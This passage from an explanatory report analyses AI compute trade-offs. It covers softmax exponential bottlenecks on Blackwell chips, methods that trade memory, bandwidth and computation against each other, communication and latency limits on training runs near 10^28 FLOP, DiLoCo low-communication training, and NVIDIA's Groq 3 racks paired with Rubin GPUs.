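On the H100, the exponentials take half as long as the matrix products and can run alongside them without adding to the total time. On the B200, the two take equally long, so any imperfection in the overlap slows the program, and even faster matrix units would not help. A core's exponential and matrix units are complements in the same way as arithmetic and HBM bandwidth.

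FlashAttention-4 gets around the shortage by computing some of the exponentials with a polynomial on the core's ordinary arithmetic units, which would otherwise be partly idle. After rounding to 16 bits, the largest error is practically the same as with the dedicated unit. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, went further and, in some cases, stopped using the dedicated unit in the main loop. Their program was 7.3 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases. In one profile, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, which leaves at most 3.7 per cent to gain at the same clock speed. In another, of a backward pass, main memory was active only 3 per cent of the time, whereas attention in training had once been limited by memory bandwidth.

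NVIDIA's B300 then doubled the rate of the exponential unit, to the 32 per clock listed in *FLAMIA* (2026), a project on low-precision attention for training. Stashuk and colleagues note that this reduces the gain from their replacement. Lower precision has the opposite effect. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) uses 4-bit numbers to speed up the matrix products, which makes softmax the bottleneck again.

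### Other trades and their exchange rates

Fan, Weng and Li (2025), in *Computation-Bandwidth-Memory Trade-offs*, sort methods like these into three kinds, which form a ring:

- **Computation for bandwidth:** process data before sending it, so that there is less to send.
- **Bandwidth for memory:** keep data elsewhere and fetch it when needed.
- **Memory for computation:** store results instead of computing them again.

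The ring covers many common methods, but trades also run in the opposite direction. Recomputation uses more arithmetic to save memory, and tiling uses more on-chip memory to save bandwidth. Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, falls outside the ring because it gives up precision. The table below gives an exchange rate for six methods. The calculated rates use the earlier Llama 3 70B example or the simple assumptions explained after the table.

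| Method | Spends | Saves | Exchange rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation recomputation | FLOP | Memory capacity | 13% more FLOP in attention avoids storing its N × N matrices | Dao and colleagues |
| Sharded optimiser state | Interconnect | Memory capacity | On 64 chips, 12 bytes per parameter become 0.19 | Calculated |
| Speculative decoding | FLOP | Memory bandwidth | 49% more FLOP per token, 70% fewer weight reads | Calculated |
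| Quantisation | Precision | Capacity, bandwidth, interconnect | Weights shrink from 16 bits to 3 or 4 | Patel and Singh |
| Prefix caching | Memory capacity | FLOP | 2.7 GB saves 0.6 s of H100 time per reuse | Calculated |
| Offloading | Link bandwidth | HBM capacity | Six times the capacity, 12.5% more total bandwidth | Lin and colleagues |

Activation recomputation usually takes extra time. A program that discards all its intermediate results and runs the forward pass again does about a third more arithmetic, since the backward pass requires about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. FlashAttention was unusual in saving both memory and time, because reading the stored matrices back would have taken longer than computing them again.

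**Sharding the optimiser state** saves memory when many chips train copies of the same model. The optimiser state is the extra numbers that training keeps for each parameter, commonly three of 4 bytes each. Each chip normally holds all of these numbers, but with sharding it holds only one slice. The chips send the gradients for each slice to the chip that holds it and receive updated weights in return, which takes no more interconnect traffic than the gradient exchange they would have needed anyway. Sharding the weights too saves more memory, but the chips then have to gather the weights an extra time, which raises traffic by about half.

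**Speculative decoding** uses a small model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, so it can produce several tokens each time it reads its weights. Suppose the small model makes four guesses, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right if the ones before it were. Each pass then yields 3.36 tokens on average, including one from the large model itself, and requires the arithmetic for five. With eight guesses, a pass yields 4.33 tokens and requires the arithmetic for nine. More guesses can never raise the average to five, and this kind of ceiling is characteristic of gross complements. The method also relies on idle arithmetic units, so rejected guesses slow the system down at batch sizes near 300, where decode becomes compute-bound.

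**Weight quantisation** saves both memory capacity and bandwidth. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, which compresses weights to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy and needs only a few GPU-hours for a model with 175 billion parameters. In the single-H100 example, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights would free 35 gigabytes. The chip could then serve 16 requests of 8,192 tokens at once instead of three, and throughput would rise from 129 to about 690 tokens per second. Even a single user would get 89 tokens per second instead of 46.

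**Prefix caching** keeps the KV cache of text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. Fan and colleagues cite Mooncake, the system behind the Kimi chatbot, as an example. For Llama 3 70B, the cache of an 8,192-token text takes 2.7 gigabytes and saves 0.6 seconds of prefill on an H100 each time a request reuses it. On a single H100, where only 10 gigabytes are free, that memory may be better used to serve another request. The operator can also keep the cache in the host computer's memory. Fetching it over the GH200's link would take about 6 milliseconds, a hundredth of the time needed to recompute it.

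**Offloading** data to host memory saves HBM capacity, but the time it adds can grow quickly as more data is moved. According to Lin and colleagues, the GH200's host memory adds 500 per cent to memory capacity but only 12.5 per cent to bandwidth. If the chip reads both memories at once, decode is fastest with about 11 per cent of the data in host memory. Up to that share, offloading saves both HBM capacity and time. One of their examples, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 32 requests, requires 40 per cent of the data to be in host memory. At that share, a decode step takes at least 3.2 times as long as if everything fitted in HBM.

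### Do these trades add up to general substitution?

Fan and colleagues say they aim to trade computation, bandwidth and memory against one another to overcome a shortage of any one. Their evidence is less general, because it comes from different systems, such as sending video to the cloud, training across many machines, and running trained models. In each, one input is plentiful and another is scarce, so it makes sense to shift the load. These examples show that programmers can correct a mismatch between a workload and its hardware, but not that they can keep replacing an input that every part of the system is short of. Fan and colleagues also start from the observation that progress in one of the three often worsens the shortage of the others, which is how complements behave.

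Their worked example of trading computation for bandwidth is about video. The sender transmits a sketch of the scene, such as outlines and movements, and the receiver uses a generative model to fill in the picture:

| Bits sent per pixel | FLOP to decode |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10⁹ |
| 0.075 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Below 0.0375 | 10¹¹ |

The first halving of the data takes 14 times as much computation and the second about 7 times as much again. Taken literally, these figures imply a σ slightly above 1, because the second halving takes a smaller multiple of computation than the first. But the figures are illustrative, and they hold constant the perceived quality of the picture rather than the picture itself. The receiver fills in plausible detail that the camera may not have recorded. That may be fine for a video call, but it would not work for sending a model's weights to a chip that needs the actual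 values. Cutting bandwidth to a quarter this way also takes about 100 times the computation, whereas the same saving in matrix multiplication takes only 16 times the on-chip memory.

### Where the savings run out

Lower bounds show that exact attention has little room to reduce memory traffic below FlashAttention's. Dao and colleagues had proved that no method could beat FlashAttention's traffic at every size M of on-chip memory, which left open whether one could at some sizes. Saha and Ye then showed that the minimum traffic with standard matrix multiplication is proportional to the smaller of N²d/√M and N²d²/M, and that FlashAttention achieves it, within a constant factor, whenever M is at least d². Faster algorithms for matrix multiplication don't lower this limit. *On Fine-Grained I/O Complexity of Attention Backward Passes* (2024) extends the result to the backward pass for large on-chip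 memories.

These proofs leave room only for a better constant factor or a different computation. A better constant factor can help a lot in practice, but the gain does not grow with the hardware. Dao and colleagues also built a version of FlashAttention that computes something different by skipping whole blocks of the score matrix. It was two to four times as fast as the original but only approximates full attention. DeepSeek's latent attention went further and changed the model before training. Whether such a change counts as substitution depends on whether the new model is as good, which can't be determined from a formula for memory traffic.

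Accuracy limits quantisation more than the other five methods in the table, which can leave a model's results unchanged apart from rounding if engineers implement them correctly. Quantisation always loses information because it uses fewer bits. Weights tolerate this well, but the numbers a model computes as it runs are harder to compress. Patel and Singh report that in models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, a few of those numbers are often around a hundred times larger than the rest, and simple 8-bit formats handle them badly. Methods that treat these outliers separately solve much of this problem. Still, going from 16 bits to 4 already halves a weight's size twice, and only two more halvings remain before it reaches a single bit.

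Most of these gains are also one-off. A program can stop writing the score matrix to memory only once. After that, new versions of FlashAttention mainly made up for changes in the hardware, and often had to be rewritten from scratch. FlashAttention-3 did not run on Blackwell chips, according to PyTorch, because NVIDIA had replaced the instructions it relied on. Between 2023 and 2026, the best reported share of peak speed was 73, 75 and 71 per cent on three successive generations of chips, so the rewrites kept attention in step with faster arithmetic but did not produce a further gain with each generation. Adding on-chip memory is the one trade here that designers can repeat with every new chip. For matrix multiplication, each doubling of arithmetic speed relative to bandwidth requires four times as much on-chip memory.

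## Training runs near 10^28 FLOP: when communication limits added chips

A buyer who needs more memory bandwidth can buy more of the same chip instead of waiting for a better one. Ten thousand H100s have ten thousand times the arithmetic throughput, memory bandwidth and memory capacity of one H100. If they could work independently, the balance between arithmetic and memory on each chip would matter little to a buyer with enough money. But chips that train the same model have to exchange data, and the smaller each chip's share of the work, the more data it exchanges per FLOP.

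### Four ways to divide the work

Training repeats a cycle called the gradient step. Each step runs one batch through a forward and a backward pass to compute the gradient (how each weight should change), then updates the weights. Engineers divide this work among chips in four ways, which differ in what the chips send each other and how often. In the table, activations are the numbers that represent a token as it passes through the model.

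| Method | What each chip holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and part of the batch | Gradients for all the weights | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every weight matrix | Partial results for every token | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few of the layers | Activations | Wherever one chip's layers end |
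| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Activations, to the chosen experts and back | In every layer with experts |

Large runs combine these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers used 64 copies of the model, cut each copy into 8 groups of layers and split every matrix 8 ways, using 4,096 GPUs in total. Combining methods keeps traffic down because the chip count is the product of the three numbers, while each method's traffic grows only with its own number.

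### Why bigger runs leave each chip less to do

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, modelled how far developers can scale training by adding chips. They assume that a run lasts three months and that a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling. They also assume that GPUs never fail and that most communication overlaps with arithmetic. These assumptions make the results optimistic.

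Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the tokens, and therefore 100 times the FLOP. To finish in the same three months, it needs 100 times the chips. If batch size grows with the cube root of model size, the batch is 2.2 times larger, so each gradient step takes about 22 times the arithmetic. Each chip therefore does about a fifth as much arithmetic per step and has about a fifth of the time to do it.

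A much larger batch would give each chip more to do, but it eventually stops helping the model learn. The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate, and averaging over more text makes it more accurate. According to a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier work at OpenAI, the progress in one step is

maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

Doubling the batch size yields 83 per cent more progress per step when the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, but only 33 per cent more when it equals the noise scale, which is the critical batch size in the formula. Beyond that point, most of the extra arithmetic is wasted.

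Giving each chip a smaller share of the work also increases communication per FLOP. Suppose a chip handles a cube-shaped block of a matrix multiplication. Halving each side of the cube cuts the chip's arithmetic to an eighth but reduces the data it exchanges only to a quarter, so the chip does half as many FLOP per byte exchanged.

### Where utilisation starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat each eight-GPU node in an H100 cluster as one large chip. Each node performs 7.9 petaFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and receives 400 gigabytes per second from other nodes. In tensor parallelism, communication takes no longer than arithmetic if the node's piece of each weight matrix is at least 26,400 numbers wide. The node must also process about 590 tokens at a time to keep memory traffic from becoming the limit.

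Those minimum sizes limit how many nodes can share the work. With a batch of 4 million tokens and a model of 100 layers, their formulas allow the following division:

- **Layers:** each node takes one, which gives 100 parts.
- **Weight matrices:** in a model with 12.6 trillion parameters, each layer can be cut into about 90 pieces of the minimum size.
- **Batch:** the pipeline needs 200 small batches to keep every layer busy, which leaves 20,000 tokens in each. At 590 tokens per node, that is enough for 34 copies of the model.

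Multiplying these gives about 306,000 nodes, or 2.4 million H100s. At peak speed, they perform 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, the amount a model of that size needs. A larger run would need more nodes, and each node's share of the work would be too small to keep its arithmetic units busy.

The full simulation defines the threshold as the training run size at which utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. On H100s, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. On the older A100s, the dense threshold is higher, at 3 × 10²⁸. An H100 has more than three times the arithmetic speed of an A100, but its links and memory bandwidth have improved less, so an H100 cluster becomes inefficient at a smaller training run, though it is still faster than an A100 cluster of the same size.

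When bandwidth is the limit and the weights stay in main memory, the formulas make the threshold proportional to

(network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² ÷ (FLOP/s)⁴

Doubling only the arithmetic speed lowers the threshold 16-fold, and doubling only the network bandwidth raises it 16-fold until latency becomes the limit. Small errors in the inputs therefore change the estimate a lot, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say theirs could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100.

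Past the threshold, extra chips still help, but less. Utilisation typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so doubling the GPUs increases throughput by 59 to 68 per cent.

### The latency limit

Latency sets a harder limit. Each layer has two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two sets in the backward pass, and each has to wait for the one before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each takes at least 9 microseconds, about half for the calculation inside the GPU and half for communication. Epoch AI works through the consequences for a model with 120 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens:

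1. One gradient step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds.
2. Three months have room for about 1.8 billion such steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 7,300 trillion tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, it can have about 370 trillion parameters.
5. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in total.

Adding chips cannot make this run larger, because the training steps must still happen in sequence. The buyer can make up for a shortage of bandwidth at increasing cost, but not for a shortage of time. Training for six months instead of three would quadruple both this limit and the utilisation threshold. However, Epoch AI notes that runs rarely last longer than six months, because the hardware and software may go out of date.

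### How close training runs are

When Epoch AI gave its warning in 2024, it estimated that the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that such runs were growing four to five times a year. It expected them to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years. That is a 400-fold increase, which at that rate would take closer to four years from late 2024, which points to the second half of 2028.

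At the same rate, the largest runs of October 2026 would use around 10²⁷ FLOP, about a twentieth of the threshold. This extrapolation is hard to check because developers of leading models seldom publish the relevant figures. Among runs with published details, DeepSeek-V3's used about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama 3.1 405B's used around 16,000 GPUs. The run in the calculation above needs 150 times as many H100s as Llama's, or about 600,000 Rubins to match the peak arithmetic of those H100s.

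Cost may limit training runs before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the H100 rental prices of September 2024. By the same arithmetic, a run at the threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $20 billion. The threshold is therefore more relevant to companies' plans than the latency limit, which is beyond any budget at those prices.

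### What happens on real clusters

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues measured these effects on up to 2,048 H100s in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024). They trained Llama 2 models with data parallelism and sharded the weights across chips to save memory, so each chip had to keep gathering weights from the others.

One experiment kept the amount of work per GPU constant while adding more GPUs. As the number of GPUs rose from 128 to 2,048, speed per GPU fell by 37 per cent, so 16 times as many GPUs trained a 7-billion-parameter model only 10 times as fast. Power per GPU fell by just 6 per cent, because GPUs that are waiting for data use almost as much power as busy ones.

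Much of that loss came from how Fernandez and colleagues had divided the work. When they added tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs, throughput rose by 53 per cent, which brought speed per GPU nearly back to its level at 128 GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix among a few GPUs, so fewer GPUs had to take part in each exchange of weights.

They had less success with a fixed batch of 32 texts of 4,096 tokens per step. Going from 2 nodes to 32 cut utilisation from 40 per cent to under 15, even with the best division of work they found. The experiment shows how a fixed batch limits parallelism, but it doesn't test the 10²⁸ FLOP threshold, because its batch is about 30 times smaller than the 4 million tokens in the model above. In further tests with 512 to 2,048 GPUs, utilisation fell by more than 30 per cent.

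They also compared A100s with H100s, using the best settings for each. Utilisation fell from 60 per cent on the A100s to 41 per cent on the H100s:

| | Increase from A100 to H100 |
|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 3.2× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7× |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1.5× |
| Bandwidth between nodes | 2× |
| Achieved training speed | 2.2× |

Training speed rose much less than peak arithmetic and only slightly more than the bandwidth between nodes. Fernandez and colleagues attribute the lower utilisation to communication that continued after the faster arithmetic had finished. Every input changed at once, so we can't estimate σ from this comparison, but the result is what we would expect if the inputs were complements.

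### Larger batches and shallower models

Both of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits are proportional to the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. Doubling the critical batch size or halving the number of layers would raise both limits fourfold on the same hardware.

How fast the critical batch grows with model size is therefore crucial, and researchers disagree about it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline is a cube-root rule. With a steeper rule from DeepSeek's 2024 work on its first language models, their threshold rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. A rule that Zhang et al. published in 2024 moves it to about 3 × 10³⁰, according to Epoch AI. More recently, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the batch size that gave the lowest loss in models of up to 2.4 billion parameters.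 (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text.)

| Rule | Power of model size with which the batch grows |
|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline | 0.33 |
| Zhang et al. | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek's 2024 rule | 0.65 |
| Charles and colleagues, ordinary data parallelism | 0.28 |

The conversions assume 20 tokens per parameter. The result from Charles and colleagues is closest to the cautious baseline, but they measured the batch size with the lowest loss, which is not quite the critical batch size, and their models were thousands of times smaller than the one at the threshold. DeepSeek's rule is also hard to apply here because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

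Even the steeper rules only postpone the latency limit. Removing it would require the batch to grow as fast as the number of training tokens, with no increase in layers, so that the number of sequential operations stayed the same. None of the rules comes near that, but under the DeepSeek rule, training runs would become prohibitively expensive long before they reached the limit.

There is less evidence on wider, shallower models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how depth grows from the models in the Chinchilla study, but the designers of those models had not tested whether a different shape would perform as well. Wider, shallower models have larger matrices to divide among chips and fewer layers to run in sequence. But nobody can say how much this would relax the limits without knowing how much performance a shallower model loses.

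### Faster and wider links

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated H100s with better links:

| H100s with | Threshold for dense models | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary links | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | – |
| A tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 5× |
| NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 20× |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 2,500× |
| Both, and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 4,500× |

Bandwidth and latency are strong complements here. Together, the two improvements raise the threshold 2,500-fold, compared with 100-fold if their effects were independent. The lower latency applies both to the network and inside the GPU, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the combination perhaps unrealistically optimistic. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

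Fernandez and colleagues expected systems with more GPUs on fast links, such as NVIDIA's GB200, to relieve the communication bottleneck, but they did not test one. In the bandwidth formula, replacing nodes of 8 GPUs with racks of 72 raises the threshold for the fall in utilisation 81-fold, if each GPU keeps the same bandwidth outside the rack. The simulation with NVLink between all GPUs showed only a 20-fold gain, so latency would limit the gain from a rack of 72 H100s to a factor of 20 at most. Newer GPUs in such racks also do arithmetic faster, which offsets part of the gain.

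### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces how often copies of a model communicate. Each copy trains on its own data, often for 30 or more steps. The system then averages the changes in the copies' weights since the last exchange, adds momentum from earlier exchanges and gives all the copies the same updated weights. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) traces the idea to an older method called Local SGD, which researchers had not shown to work well for training large language models from scratch.

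Charles and colleagues reduced total communication more than 100-fold in this way. Exchanging weights every 30 steps accounts for a factor of 30, and larger batches can account for much of the rest because they mean fewer steps. The table compares DiLoCo's loss with that of ordinary data parallelism. A positive number means DiLoCo produced a worse model.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
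|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | – |

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale relative to data parallelism. With four copies of the model, though, the gap stopped shrinking after 2.4 billion parameters, perhaps because they predicted the settings for the larger models instead of tuning them. The comparison with data parallelism also understates how much reduced communication raises the loss. DiLoCo with a single copy doesn't reduce communication, but it had a lower loss than data parallelism at every size because the momentum step itself helps. At 10 billion parameters, using four copies instead of one raised the loss by about 0.5 per cent.

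In simulations, the saving makes slow links between data centres usable. For training to spend half its time computing, a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would need 324 gigabits per second with data parallelism, but only 4.3 with DiLoCo and an exchange every 100 steps. The original DiLoCo sends everything in one burst, so it doesn't reduce peak traffic. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues.

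That overlap can make training unstable. When *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reproduced it at 1.5 billion parameters without dividing the model into parts, training broke down with both sets of settings tried. Another successor, described in *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025), saves compute and memory by having each node update only some of the weights between exchanges. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way was similar in quality to those trained with earlier low-communication methods, but needed 15 per cent fewer FLOP and up to 47 per cent less memory to train.

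The largest tests come from Google. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets each copy of the model train at its own pace, so a failed or slow chip doesn't hold up the other copies. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for data parallelism, and 58.8 against 58.7 on vision. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth that data parallelism did. Results were also similar for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters.

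This independence becomes more valuable as clusters grow because failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left out, become more frequent. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In Google's simulation of a cluster that size, data parallelism does useful work only 40 per cent of the time, even when the run can continue with fewer chips, compared with 80 per cent for eight independent copies. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

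Not every test has matched ordinary training. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), which adapts the timing of exchanges, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.25 points lower than one trained with data parallelism on IFEval, a test of instruction following. But this was fine-tuning, so the model had already learned most of what it knew.

DiLoCo reduces the bandwidth needed between copies of a model, but not within each copy. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) classes it with methods that reduce traffic between copies, rather than those that split one model across chips. In the example at the threshold, DiLoCo would cut traffic among the 34 copies, but each copy would still be spread over 72,000 GPUs that have to communicate in every layer. Each copy would also have to take its steps in sequence.

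DiLoCo could raise the latency limit by allowing larger batches. In the fits by Charles and colleagues, the best batch size grows with model size to the power of 0.44 to 0.51, compared with 0.28 for data parallelism. At 10 billion parameters, the best batch size for DiLoCo with two copies of the model is about three times as large as for data parallelism. If the critical batch size grew by the same factor, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits would rise about tenfold. The gain would be larger for bigger models, but only if a trend from models of up to 2.4 billion parameters continued into the trillions.

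## Groq 3 racks and high-bandwidth flash: hardware built in different proportions

Buying more of the same chip adds every input in the same proportion, including those the buyer already has enough of. Designers can instead build different kinds of chip and give each the part of the work that suits it. NVIDIA did this in 2026 when it paired its Rubin GPUs with chips from Groq, a start-up whose technology it had licensed the previous December. The deal was reportedly worth $20 billion, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). Memory makers are developing another option, stacks of flash memory that hold far more data than HBM but take longer to deliver it.

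### A fast chip with very little memory

The Groq 3 chip keeps its data in SRAM instead of HBM. SRAM, which other processors use for their caches, is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon per byte.

| | Rubin | Groq 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
| Arithmetic (8-bit) | 17.5 petaFLOP/s | 1.2 petaFLOP/s |
| Links to nearby chips | 3 TB/s | 2.5 TB/s |
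| Time to read the whole memory once | 15 ms | 0.003 ms |
| Arithmetic intensity at the roofline's crossover | 911 FLOP per byte | 8 FLOP per byte |

CRN quotes NVIDIA's comparison, which puts Groq's bandwidth at seven times Rubin's. The comparison uses the 22 terabytes per second that NVIDIA first listed for Rubin. With the current figure of 19.2 terabytes per second, the ratio is nearly eight.

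With 8-bit weights, a Groq chip therefore needs a batch of only 4 tokens per copy of the weights to keep its arithmetic units busy, while a Rubin needs about 460. The difference is greatest for mixture-of-experts models, where each expert receives only a few of the tokens in a batch. If DeepSeek-V3 routes tokens evenly, a batch of 128 gives each expert 4, enough to keep a Groq chip busy. A Rubin would need a batch of about 14,600.

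The Groq chip's weakness is its small memory capacity. At 8 bits, the weights of Llama 3 70B would fill 140 chips. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes, so after loading the weights it would have room for the KV caches of 21 requests of 8,192 tokens, or of a single request of 100,000 tokens. A rack of 72 Rubins has about 160 times as much memory.

Ma and Patterson use this shortage to argue against SRAM-only designs. Groq and Cerebras, a rival whose chip fills an entire silicon wafer, planned to do without external memory. That was plausible when they started about a decade ago, but language models soon outgrew the space on their chips, and both companies had to add DRAM. In *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) also argue that Groq systems on their own cannot serve tokens economically at scale, because the weights leave little room for the caches that large batches need. But they also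 say that customers will pay a large premium for the speed.

The chip also has a supply advantage. Samsung makes it on an older process than the one TSMC uses for leading AI chips. Patel and colleagues point out that NVIDIA can produce it without using scarce HBM or its allocation of TSMC's capacity.

### Splitting each layer between two kinds of chip

NVIDIA deals with the capacity problem by leaving the KV cache on the GPUs. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which reads the cache, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately with fixed weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are feed-forward blocks. NVIDIA runs prefill and attention on Rubin GPUs and can run the feed-forward blocks on Groq chips.

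Feed-forward weights made up 95 to 99 per cent of the stored size of every open model that StorageReview analysed in *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026). These weights do not grow as the conversation gets longer. StorageReview notes that a longer context therefore adds work and data only on the GPU side, and that the number of Groq racks depends only on the model.

NVIDIA also describes two other ways to combine the racks:

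| Arrangement | Rubin GPUs | Groq chips | Data between the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by phase | Prefill | All of decode | The KV cache, once per turn |
| Split within each layer | Prefill and attention | Feed-forward blocks | Activations, in every full-attention layer for every token |
| Speculative decoding | The large model | A small model that guesses ahead | Draft tokens and corrections |

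Splitting each layer requires the lowest network latency. If DeepSeek-V3 used the same message formats as in its training, each token would require moving 21.5 kilobytes per layer, or 1.3 megabytes over 61 layers. A 500-token answer would require moving about 0.66 gigabytes in 61,000 messages. Splitting by phase would require moving about 0.6 gigabytes of KV cache for an 8,192-token prompt, but in a single transfer before decoding starts.

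The main drawback of so many messages is delay. At 500 tokens per second for each user, a speed NVIDIA used in its March 2026 presentation, a 61-layer model has 33 microseconds per layer. In that time, the GPUs must compute attention and send the result, and the Groq chips must process it and send it back. If each crossing took 5 microseconds, the two crossings would take nearly a third of the time. Patel and colleagues warn that this routing between GPUs and Groq chips can become the bottleneck when latency targets are strict.

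NVIDIA divides the requests into micro-batches so that neither group of chips sits idle while the other works. The GPUs compute attention for one micro-batch while the Groq chips process another. This raises utilisation, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any single token.

Pairing Groq chips with GPUs also takes extra hardware, because Groq chips follow a schedule that a compiler fixes in advance, down to the clock cycle, while GPUs deliver results at less predictable times. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), NVIDIA connects the two with programmable chips called FPGAs.

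Other companies are trying similar combinations. Amazon is pairing its Trainium 3 chips with Cerebras's, according to daily.dev's summary of an article in *The Register*.

### How many racks a large model needs

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. At 128 gigabytes per rack, it needs four Groq racks, or 1,024 chips, which leaves 12 gigabytes for everything else. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only just fits, because its 1.02 trillion feed-forward weights take up 510 of the 512 gigabytes.

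The current chip may not achieve this density. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the chip supports no number format smaller than 8 bits, and that NVIDIA's 4-bit format will arrive with the next version in 2027. Unless the software can store weights at 4 bits and expand them before use, the same model would need eight racks.

StorageReview estimates that DeepSeek-R1 needs roughly five racks at 8 bits per weight. Its 669 billion feed-forward weights would fill 5.2 racks, so in practice it might need a sixth rack. Together, the racks hold one copy of the feed-forward weights, and the operator still needs GPUs for everything else.

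Each rack also carries 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory, but data stored there does not benefit from the SRAM's bandwidth. Patel and colleagues suggest using the DDR5 for KV caches when an operator wants the Groq racks to handle all of decode.

### Performance claims and benchmarks

NVIDIA claims that Rubin and Groq racks together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous-generation GB200 NVL72. The claim applies to trillion-parameter models with long contexts at 400 tokens per second per user, and NVIDIA's product page labels it a projection. It doesn't isolate the contribution of the Groq chips, because Rubin is also faster than the GPUs it replaces. The choice of speed also favours the new system, since GPUs produce few tokens in total when they serve each user that fast.

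The one independent measurement comes from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and services. It tested Gemma 4, Google's dense 31-billion-parameter model, on a Groq system in NVIDIA's own data centre. The median speed was 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000. ServeTheHome reports that this is about four times the speed of the nearest public competitor, which appears to be Cerebras.

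At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes about 290 microseconds. If every chip read at full speed at once, the rack could read all 31 billion weights, at one byte each, in less than one microsecond, so memory bandwidth does not limit the speed. The layers have to run in sequence, and the chips have to exchange results between steps. This probably takes up most of the 290 microseconds, which would also explain why a context ten times as long did not change the speed.

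NVIDIA's engineers worked hard to shorten these delays. On most networks, a chip must request a transfer and wait for a free link. The Groq compiler assigns every transfer to a link in advance, and a chip starts sending a result as soon as 320 bytes of it are ready. Very high bandwidth does little for decode without equally responsive links, so the two inputs are complements here too.

The benchmark uses Gemma 4, which fits in one rack. It does not test the arrangement for which NVIDIA makes its largest claims, a trillion-parameter model that needs several racks and a fast connection to the GPUs. NVIDIA has published only a projection for a model that size.

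The speed also comes with lower total output. ServeTheHome reports from NVIDIA's Hot Chips talk that a Groq rack decodes 11,000 tokens per second with Gemma 4, enough for only about three users at the benchmark speed. By the earlier best-case calculation, eight H100s produce 8,900 tokens per second from Llama 3 70B, a model more than twice the size. NVIDIA's own curves show that moving more work to the Groq chips raises the speed for each user but lowers total throughput per watt. GPUs remain more efficient for operators who can accept slower answers.

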